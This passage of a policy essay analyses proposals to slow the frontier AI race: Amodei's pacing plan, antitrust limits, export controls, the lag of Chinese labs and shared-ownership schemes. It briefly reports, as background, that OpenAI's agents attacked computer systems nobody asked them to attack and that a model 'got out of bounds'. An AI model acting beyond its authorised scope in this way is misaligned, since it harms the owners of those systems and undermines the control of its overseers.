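Anthropic's chief executive proposed something much larger in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, and proposed three steps:

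1. Companies give outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to check but does not cause one. The other steps need rivals or governments to act too. That fits Gan's result that one lab gets about a quarter of the benefit while giving up most of its chance at the prize. A company that wanted credit for caution without slowing down would also say this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list on the stock market when Amodei published his essay, and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

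The leaders of rival labs, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. But an agreement to slow down together could break antitrust law, which normally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

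On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

An apparent advantage of common ownership is that labs don't have to agree on anything if their managers slow down because their own shareholders would gain. But that works only if managers already care about those shareholders' other holdings. An investor who carried promises from one lab to another could be accused of collusion, just as the labs could if they agreed directly, so this advantage would weaken as shared owners tried more actively to bring about a slowdown.

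On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers of protection at each company: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. It might still make development safer. But in Gan's model, if every lab raised safety from 5% to 25% of its computing, racing labs would also raise research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall only to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

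By November, Amodei had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for an AI law and listed steps Anthropic had taken towards them voluntarily. A law would bind every American lab, whoever owned it, and the companies would no longer need an agreement that a court might find illegal.

### Did investors or China play a part?

Investors do not appear to have caused any of this. OpenAI stopped because a model had got out of bounds, Amodei cited the technology and an accident, and the people who sued over a slowdown were customers. Google and Nvidia signed the accord, but their commitments cover their own AI systems, not the labs they have invested in. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

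If anything, Anthropic seems to have expected its new shareholders to prefer speed. Mowshowitz thinks that, to sound like a normal company, it played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its listing documents. Lawyers write such documents cautiously, so this is only weak evidence. But a company that thought investors wanted a slower race would have had good reason to say it supported one.

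Foreign competition had a clearer influence on the plans, though it affected the order of the steps more than the decision to slow down. Amodei writes of "authoritarian governments" without naming China, and promises that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the United States' lead. His plan lets democratic countries begin before any deal with their rivals, so the lead has to be large enough to cover the delay. The accord has no Chinese signatory and doesn't need one, since it doesn't slow its members down.

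Gan's two-country model gives a rough idea of how long the leading country could delay and keep its lead. If that country cut research to 2.5% of its computing, it would finish in about 38 months instead of 18 and still be ahead. That delay is near the upper end of Amodei's one to two years. The follower, still racing, would account for 33 of the remaining 57 percentage points of risk.

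## Could Chinese developers take up the slack?

Chinese developers could offset some of the slowdown, mainly by catching up with the American labs that had slowed. They would find it much harder to make the advances those labs were no longer making. Their best model is about three months behind the American frontier on one common index, and six to eight months behind on some other tests. But China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and its labs seem to learn a good deal from the American models they are trying to match.

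### How far behind are they?

The strongest Chinese model is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on 23 October 2026. On 4 November the company published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can now run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days it lagged behind closed models. He took its score on an index that puts old and new models on one scale, then found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to do so, 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

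Other measures give longer lags.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag behind the American frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a general index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight models, on its own general index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models, by the length of task they can finish | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on cybersecurity tasks | 6–7 months |
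| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models, on its own general index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a suite of tests | About 8 months |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks in its index. CAISI (2026) is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The open-weight figures are a fair guide to Chinese models because most of the best open models are Chinese. The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the task-length figure from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

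Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring every generation of models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. Once the leading models get nearly everything right on a test, a follower can close the gap on that test without matching them on newer tasks.

In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the open models' lag on a popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe this result and repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks. The average lag stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's count.

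The gap also widens and narrows as labs release models at different times. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to narrow the gap between open and closed models on its main index from 12 points to 3. By early December, Kimi trailed the leaders by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger models in the meantime.

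Still, the gap has narrowed greatly since early 2023, when participants at a closed-door meeting of Chinese technology insiders broadly agreed that their labs were about two years behind, according to Tech Buzz China Insider. The lag is now three to eight months and has stayed fairly steady, so Chinese labs are improving about as fast as American ones, with far fewer chips. They could be using their chips better, learning from the leaders, or both, and which it is largely determines what they would do if the leaders slowed down.

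### State plans, money and free weights

In 2017 China's government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its more practical "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for over 70% take-up of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *Stack battles* (García-Herrero and Martens, 2026) describes subsidies, cheap energy and preferences in government purchasing as part of a strategy to close the gap with the United States. China also uses diplomacy against American export controls.

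Low revenue is unlikely to hold the Chinese labs back. The six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Private investors alone might not tolerate that for long. But the consultancy Creative Strategies, in *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, thinks China sees AI as an arms race between countries and may build capacity before it makes business sense.

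State backing makes a Chinese lab a more determined rival, but it doesn't necessarily make the lab respond more to what its competitors do. A lab that already works as fast as its chips allow can't speed up when others slow down. Meeting the AI Plus targets also depends much more on having cheap, capable models in wide use than on having the best model in the world. But if American labs slowed enough for China to take the lead, Chinese officials might decide that leading was worth much more money.

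Releasing weights for free helps the Chinese labs get around part of their chip shortage. A company that wants to use Kimi can run it on its own chips or rent it from a cloud provider, so Moonshot doesn't have to serve every user itself. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) points out that Chinese models now spread through American cloud services. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

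Price also helps Chinese developers compete. By Mozilla's count, the best open model in September cost about 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower. If the commonly owned labs held back their next models, some of their customers could move to a Chinese model within days. That would make easing off more expensive for the shared owners, because the labs would lose customers long before a safer race brought any benefit.

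But free weights spread existing capabilities. They take customers from the leaders without making the next model better, and Moonshot probably earns less when somebody else hosts Kimi. They could speed up frontier progress only indirectly, by giving other developers a stronger model to start from.

### The shortage of chips

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That would give China about a seventh of the American total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the figure lower, at under 5% of the American total in 2026, excluding any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

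Chinese developers get their computing from several places. The table uses Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, as the unit.

| Source | Estimated size | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips, 2026 production | 880,000 H100s' worth | Shortage of advanced memory |
| Chips smuggled in through 2025 | 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million | American enforcement |
| Licensed Nvidia H200s | Up to 100,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent | Licences from both governments |
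| American chips rented through the cloud | Could add over 60% to what China owns | The American rule of November 2026 |

Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which puts China's total at the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s. Nvidia will make the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026 alone.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will build around 1.5 million AI chips this year, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is much less powerful, so Epoch AI puts the total computing power of Huawei's chips at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's main problem is getting high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. It has relied on Korean memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile should run out this year. With only Chinese memory, the computing power it produces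 could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

A report published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the export controls should stay and reaches a similar conclusion with a different forecast. It forecasts that even if Huawei's production grew very fast, its output would fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

There are some signs of faster progress in Chinese chipmaking. Chinese chipmakers' profits rose by 2,850% in the first half of the year, and shares in the Dutch company ASML fell sharply on news that a state-backed Chinese company would mass-produce lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, Semafor reported. But Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce the most advanced of these machines until after 2030. For now, even Huawei's flagship data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's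 Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

#### What the export rules now say

American rules on chip sales have loosened a little, while those on rented chips have tightened. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). The H200 is a generation or more behind Nvidia's best chips, which stayed under the stricter policy.

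In July the official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived in China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance has to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and accepts having less computing power now to become more independent later.

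The larger change concerns renting chips abroad. Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in a foreign data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for American chips if they will give companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent more than a set amount of computing at one data centre or a linked group of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips.

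Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials suspect that chips sold there end up in China. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia.

If King's figure of 60% is about right, losing all their rented chips would cut Chinese developers' computing by more than a third. The rule will probably cut it by less, since developers can stay under the limit or get licences, and some will find ways around it. Even so, the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's next large model, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that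 Moonshot's next release could take 12 months or longer instead of six.

#### Why a slowdown elsewhere frees no chips for China

In the contest model, leakage disappears when the outsider cannot buy more effort, and Chinese labs are close to that position. Moonshot, for example, is already using all the chips it can get. It pieced together capacity from several cloud providers to develop Kimi K3, Semafor reports, and it paused new subscriptions when users neared the limit of its servers, according to Creative Strategies.

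If chips traded as freely as oil, American labs that slowed down would leave more chips for everyone else, and Chinese labs would buy them. Export controls restrict sales to China, so the spare chips would mostly go to other American companies.

Chinese labs could still respond to some extent by moving chips from serving users to training. Releasing weights for free makes this easier because other companies can serve the models. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train at home and serve their models from abroad. But a lab can move its chips to training only once, and it gives up revenue by doing so.

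The controls could also change. In recent months Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) predicts that American policy will fall somewhere between trading controls away in deals with China and enforcing them strictly. If American labs bought fewer chips, Nvidia would have more left to sell and a stronger reason to lobby for sales to China. A slowdown could therefore weaken the controls that keep its leakage low.

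### How much do they learn from the leaders?

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records its answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the work of finding out how to solve the problems. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained small open models on about 800,000 samples from its own larger model, R1, and the best of them came close to the performance of an OpenAI reasoning model of the time.

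American labs say that Chinese labs distill their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, so the labs probably differ a lot in how much they depend on Claude. American security agencies also made accusations in the autumn, and OpenAI published its first report on countering distillation (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). The American labs have a commercial interest in these accusations, but they also hold the account records.

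Outside tests offer some indirect evidence of distillation. When the British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at hacking tasks and failed the hardest levels. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. American labs try to stop their public models from helping with hacking, so a model trained on their outputs would have few good examples to learn from. But Moonshot may also have put less work into hacking, so the result isn't conclusive.

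Moonshot replies that Kimi K3 improved because of its original design. It points to a new method of adjusting the model's weights during training and a form of attention, the mechanism that relates one part of a text to another, that needs less computation. 佘 adds that these ideas plainly didn't come from copying answers, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was released after the American labs had strengthened their defences. Until then, Chinese developers had released only lighter, faster models since late July, and some observers had taken the lack of a flagship as proof that they could not manage without distillation.

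Both sides could be right, because a better design lowers the cost of training and distillation supplies better training data. K3.1 Pro is also weaker evidence of independence than it looks. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), it is a further-trained version of K3 rather than a new model. Moonshot released it only three months after K3, so it could have used data gathered before the defences went up, and distilled answers help most in this later stage of training.

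Distillation is also only one way to learn from a leader, and better account checks would not stop the others. Chinese labs read American papers and hire people who have worked in American labs. When a competitor releases a model that can do something new, they learn that it is possible and worth the computing power.

### Catching up and pushing forward

No Chinese lab has yet held the overall lead, and every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models do sometimes beat American ones. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in one ranking of front-end coding. K3.1 Pro also overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index.

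Catching up is easier than leading. A follower knows which abilities are within reach and roughly which methods worked, so it can skip the experiments that failed. A lab at the frontier has to run them, which takes a lot of chips.

Gan's catch-up rule covers a leader that stops, but the same two-country model can also show what happens if the leader only slows down. The follower gains on it until their speeds match, and the gap that remains, as a fraction of the original, is:

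remaining gap = [s × (1 + u) − 1] ÷ u

Here s is the leader's new speed as a fraction of its old one, and u is again the initial ratio of diffusion (what the follower learns from the leader) to the follower's own research. In Gan's example, u is 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. If the leader halves its speed, the remaining gap is (0.5 × 4.9 − 1) ÷ 3.9, or 37% of the original. But the leader takes twice as long to cover any distance, so a three-month lead shrinks only to about 2.2 months.

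| The leader's new speed | If 80% of the follower's progress is diffusion | If half of it is diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the old speed | Lead falls from 3 months to 2.7 | Lead falls to 2 months |
| 50% | Lead falls to 2.2 months | Follower draws level |
| 25% | Lead falls to 0.7 months | Follower overtakes and sets the pace at 50% |
| Stops | Follower overtakes after 6 months and sets the pace at 20% | Follower overtakes after about 4 months and sets the pace at 50% |

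As long as the leader stays ahead, the follower eventually slows by the same proportion as the leader. Leakage is then negative, because the follower slows too instead of making up for the leader's lost progress. The follower takes over the frontier only if the leader cuts deeply, and it then advances the frontier at the speed of its own research.

The 80% is illustrative, and nobody has measured the true share. The calculation also assumes that the follower's own research stays constant, which is reasonable while chips are short. If a Chinese lab with u = 3.9 doubled its own research, it would overtake any leader that fell below about 40% of its old speed, instead of 20%. The slowdowns that common ownership could plausibly cause are much too small to reach either threshold. They would still shorten the American lead slightly, and a closer race can tempt labs to cut corners.

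### Outside rivals in the West

American companies would probably take up some of the slack before Chinese ones did. Export rules don't stop a Western developer from buying Nvidia's best chips or renting as many as it can pay for. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing probably doesn't go to the frontier labs, so a well-funded newcomer could find capacity even before anyone slowed down.

SpaceX is the outsider best placed to take up the slack, because Elon Musk controls it whoever else owns its shares. It has the world's largest AI data centre and is renting computing capacity to Anthropic. If Anthropic slowed down and needed less of that capacity when the contract came up for renewal, Musk could use it to train Grok. Meta is in a similar position under Mark Zuckerberg. Smaller American start-ups with few shared investors would find it easier to hire researchers who were unhappy with a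 slower pace.

Europe would gain less. García-Herrero and Martens think it unlikely to catch up in chips or models, and Bruegel, the Brussels think tank that published their analysis, suggests that Europe specialise in areas such as AI for cars and climate modelling. The French developer Mistral could win some customers who want a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese, but customers switching to a weaker model would not advance the frontier of AI capability.

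Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December by Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than Kimi. Amazon has the chips to speed up, but it owns large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has a reason not to take too many of their customers.

### What would make leakage large, small or negative

How much of a slowdown leaks away depends on how deep and long it is and on who can get chips.

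| Leakage | What would have to be true | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Chinese labs get many more chips, through looser controls or better domestic ones, and make most of their progress themselves. Or a Western outsider with plenty of chips decides to overtake. | Controls have just tightened on rented chips. SpaceX and Meta could expand now. |
| Small | Chips stay scarce in China, and the slowdown is too short for anyone to build new capacity. | True of the Chinese labs, at least for the next year or two. |
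| Negative | Followers rely on the leaders' models and methods, and the leaders slow down without stopping. Or the rivals come to fear a disaster themselves. | Plausible for some Chinese labs, but nobody knows how far they depend on the leaders. |

A longer slowdown makes large leakage more likely. During a pause of a few months, Chinese labs could close much of the gap, but they would not have the chips to go much further. If a slowdown lasted into the 2030s, Chinese factories might by then be making advanced chips in quantity, and Beijing would have a clear reason to pay for them.

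## Could ownership be extended to the outside rivals?

Ownership could in theory be extended to the outside rivals, but law and politics now block the arrangements that would slow them most. If Western investors bought shares in DeepSeek, its founder would have no more reason to hold back, because he would still own nothing in its competitors. He would have more reason if he held a large stake in Anthropic or OpenAI, and so might the Chinese government if it received a good part of the American labs' profits.

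Such a stake would have to meet three conditions to slow a rival:

- The rival's owners can legally hold the shares.
- The shares carry some influence, or at least a claim on profits that the owners can rely on.
- The people who set the rival's pace care about those profits.

None of the main proposals meets all three today.

| Proposal | Can the rival's owners hold the stake? | Can they rely on it? | Would the rival's decision-makers care? |
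|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese investors buy into American labs | Probably only small stakes, through the stock market | Few votes, and Washington could freeze the shares | Founders might, the government probably not much |
| American and Chinese labs swap shares | Mostly not | Either government could freeze them | Yes, if the lab is after profit |
| Labs share profits by contract | Perhaps, but nobody has tried | Only if some court can enforce it | Yes, if the lab is after profit |
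| A public fund buys into labs in every country | The fund can, if the labs are listed | The fund gets few votes | No, because the rival itself gains no stake |

### Bostrom's open shareholding

The most developed proposal is *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*. Under this model, one or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence and sell shares to investors all over the world. The home government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares. In a preface to a later version, Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo" and said he did not hold it with great conviction, but wanted to develop it so that people could compare it with other options.

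Private citizens, pension funds and governments could all buy shares. That includes the governments of strategic rivals, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Voting rights would be more restricted than rights to profits. In Bostrom's example, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might go only to founders and to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

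Suppose a company had 80 one-vote shares, 19 ten-vote shares and a single share with 1,000 votes. A country that bought 20 of the one-vote shares would receive 20% of the profits but only about 1.6% of the votes. It could qualify for more votes by accepting the framework, so the tiers also reward cooperation.

Bostrom thinks foreign shareholders might race less because they could profit from the leading project without beating it. Politicians and business people in rival countries might also own shares personally, and would then lose money if their government attacked the company.

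Bostrom doesn't expect shareholding on these terms to have a large effect. He calls it "certainly not enough to make U.S. rivals abandon their own AGI efforts", though it might make those efforts a little smaller or less urgent. Even if a rival such as China owned a lot of American shares and trusted the United States to respect them, it might keep its own projects for fear of depending on American technology. Bostrom can imagine circumstances in which shares would be decisive, for example if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing would be extremely dangerous.

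The three-lab contest gives a rough idea of what a stake at Bostrom's 20% limit could do. If whoever controls lab C also receives 20% of the profits of A and B, they get 0.2 of the prize even when C loses. Winning is therefore worth only 0.8 more than losing, instead of 1, and C cuts its effort from 0.222 to 0.142, or by 36%. A and B own nothing in C, so each increases its effort slightly, from 0.222 to 0.237. Total effort falls by about 8%.

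Few people who control a Chinese lab could afford such a stake. If DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns 70% of the company, he would need 7% of Anthropic to put a profit weight of 0.1 on it. That stake would have cost about $111 billion at Anthropic's market value on 3 December, while DeepSeek's last funding round valued the whole company at about $92 billion. The Chinese government could afford 20% of Anthropic, at about $316 billion, but it would be the buyer least interested in dividends.

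### Swapping shares or profits

Labs could also buy shares in one another. If A, B and C each owned 10% of the other two, each would put a weight of about 0.11 on each rival's profit, and total effort in the contest would fall by 11%. All three would cut effort equally, so none would fall behind the others. Founder control wouldn't cancel the effect, because the companies themselves would own the shares, as Google owns shares in Anthropic.

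A swap would also remove the obstacle that Gilo and colleagues found, which was that a truce gets no easier to keep if even one firm has no stake in a rival. If each of three firms owns a fraction α of each of the others, a truce can hold when:

δ ≥ 1 − (1 + α) ÷ (3 × (1 − α))

The threshold for δ, the value a firm puts on next period's profit, falls from 0.67 with no stakes to 0.59 with a stake (α) of 10% and 0.5 with a stake of 20%.

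A fair swap would be hard to arrange between labs of very different sizes. In July investors valued Moonshot at $35 billion, so 10% of it was worth $3.5 billion, which would buy only about 0.2% of Anthropic. Anthropic would then put a weight of 0.1 on Moonshot, while Moonshot would put a weight of about 0.002 on Anthropic. Anthropic, the leader, would have a reason to avoid harming Moonshot, but Moonshot would have almost no reason to avoid harming Anthropic.

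Law is the larger obstacle. American merger law forbids share purchases, including partial stakes, that may substantially lessen competition. A share swap meant to slow the AI race would be hard to defend under that test. The American rule on investing in China would also bar an American lab from buying shares in DeepSeek or Moonshot while they are private, and Chinese officials would have to approve any American investment.

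Two listed groups might be able to swap stakes. In 2017 the music services Spotify and Tencent Music swapped stakes of just under 10%, but they mostly operated in different countries, and neither made anything that a government considered vital to its security.

Labs could share profits by contract instead. Suppose three labs agree that the winner will pay 30% of the prize into a pool, which all three then split equally. The winner ends up with 80% of the prize and each loser with 10%. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from the whole prize to 70% of it, so total effort falls by 30%. This reduces effort much more than the share swap does, but it is less attractive to a leader. A lab with a 60% chance of winning would expect to pay in 18% of the prize and get back 10%, so it would join only if racing less saved it more than 8% of the prize.

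The contract also needs someone to enforce it. An American court could make OpenAI pay Anthropic, but it would struggle to make Moonshot pay either of them. A winner could also hide profits by spending them inside the company. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) raises this objection to windfall clauses, under which companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. No authority above national governments can enforce such promises. The paper proposes a voluntary scheme, funded by the surplus from the race, to speed up learning about safety. A lab that expected to win would still have the least reason to join.

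A proposal on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, goes further by merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one. If the two countries only promised to share their best models, either could secretly keep a better one. If the merged lab stayed ahead of every other lab, both countries would know they had the best AI available. Governments would get access to the technology, which they probably want more than dividends. But the lab would have to stay ahead of any secret government project too, and it would need approval from two governments that currently restrict much smaller investments.

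### A public fund that buys into every country's labs

RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new economic institutions, has published an essay arguing for public equity in AI companies, meaning a stake that belongs to society as a whole. Several governments could extend the idea across borders through a joint fund that buys shares in American and Chinese developers. Bostrom similarly suggests that, ideally, a body under United Nations control might hold some of the shares.

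At recent valuations, 10% stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI would cost about $283 billion in total, and 10% stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot about $13 billion. The fund could buy listed shares in the US and China, as Norway's wealth fund already does, but it probably still couldn't buy stakes in DeepSeek or ByteDance. Anthropic's share structure gives its founders 50.1% of the general vote, so even 20% of the ordinary shares would carry only about 10% of that vote.

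The fund would want every lab to consider the others' profits, but the people running the labs would own no more of their rivals than before. If the fund bought new shares from the labs instead of existing shares from other investors, the money could also speed up the race.

A fund owned jointly by the American and Chinese governments would give each government income from the other country's labs. The fund could also distribute that income to citizens, which might build some public support for avoiding conflict between the labs. But its effect would still depend on whether the governments care about dividends.

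### What keeps Chinese money out of American labs

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. As Bostrom notes, it can block a controlling stake and sometimes a large minority stake. It can also approve a purchase on condition that the buyer accepts limits on ownership, votes or access to information.

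Since 2018 the committee has also been able to review small stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, private technical information or a say in important decisions. It generally does not review small, passive purchases on the stock market. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to use such reviews to keep investors linked to China out of American technology, though his memorandum welcomed passive foreign investment. A Chinese investor can therefore own a small stake in an American company if it brings no influence, and American law allows Americans roughly the same in China.

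Anthropic would probably not welcome a large Chinese shareholder, judging by its policy on customers. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies majority-owned by owners based in China or other places it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data with the intelligence services. The policy does not cover Anthropic's own shareholders, but it shows that Anthropic sees Chinese ownership itself as a risk.

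SpaceX excluded investors in mainland China and Hong Kong from its June 2026 share offering. The banks cited the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control trade in American defence technology. But those rules did not forbid Chinese investors from subscribing, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site relaying a Bloomberg report. SpaceX chose to tell its banks not to give them shares.

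Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026) reports that several banks also turned away Chinese and Hong Kong institutions from Anthropic's November offering, again citing ITAR. These arms rules are a much more obvious concern for SpaceX, which builds rockets, than for a company that sells a chatbot. ChinaTechNews' *China investors being shut out as some AI firms go public* (2026) reports that OpenAI is likely to impose the same restriction when it lists.

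The companies could easily do without this money. SpaceX attracted $250 billion of orders for its $75 billion offering, according to China Daily's *SpaceX IPO underscores growing politicization of global tech investment* (2026), and Kommersant reports that demand for Anthropic's shares was about six times the supply.

The exclusions did not cover trading on Nasdaq after the offerings. A Hong Kong fund that waited for Anthropic to start trading would have paid $111.50 a share at the open, about a third more than the $83 offering price (Xinhua, *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO*, 2026). *Blocked from SpaceX IPO, Chinese investors get creative to catch a ride* (Chen, 2026) describes how investors can also buy shares in related companies. But small savers who buy a supplier's shares have no control over a Chinese lab, so their profits give that lab no reason to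 slow down.

Other rules would complicate a larger stake. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a guide to the China-related risks in Anthropic's prospectus, notes that an American rule in force since April 2025 restricts, and sometimes prohibits, giving certain kinds of data to investors in China. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that the US government is paying more attention to AI companies' contacts with Chinese state bodies. A lab that took Chinese government money would attract that attention.

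### Would dividends matter to a government?

A company can weigh its own profits against a rival's because both are money, but a government that wants AI for its armed forces, intelligence services or independence cannot make such a simple comparison.

The contest model can include this by raising the value of winning. Suppose lab C's controller values winning at V, where V = 1 is the commercial prize alone. A 20% stake in A and B lowers that value by 0.2, however large V is.

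| Value of winning to C's controller | C's effort with no stake | C's effort with 20% of A and B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (money only) | 0.222 | 0.142 | −36% |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.442 | −8% |
| 5 | 0.744 | 0.735 | −1% |

If the Chinese government valued the security benefits of winning at four times the commercial prize, even Bostrom's maximum stake would hardly affect its effort. Nobody knows the true figure, and it probably differs between officials who mainly want economic growth and those who mainly worry about war. It is also likely to rise as AI becomes more useful to armies, so the stake would have less effect as the race became more dangerous.

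Shares don't give a government access to the technology. Anthropic doesn't offer its products in China, so a Chinese shareholder would own part of a company whose models the country could not officially use. Even friendly countries can lose access, whether or not they own shares. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took them offline, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic restored them after the government lifted the restrictions.

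Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in the 1960s, is a useful precedent. Member countries held shares and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Bostrom points out that the Soviet Union still built a rival system, Intersputnik, with other socialist countries, and that several countries launched national or regional satellites. They wanted communications that nobody else could switch off, which a share of Intelsat's profits did not provide.

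Governments might respond better to an offer of technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because each side gains by keeping it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the countries is neither too wide nor too narrow. A gap of three to eight months could easily be too narrow.

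### Frozen and confiscated shares

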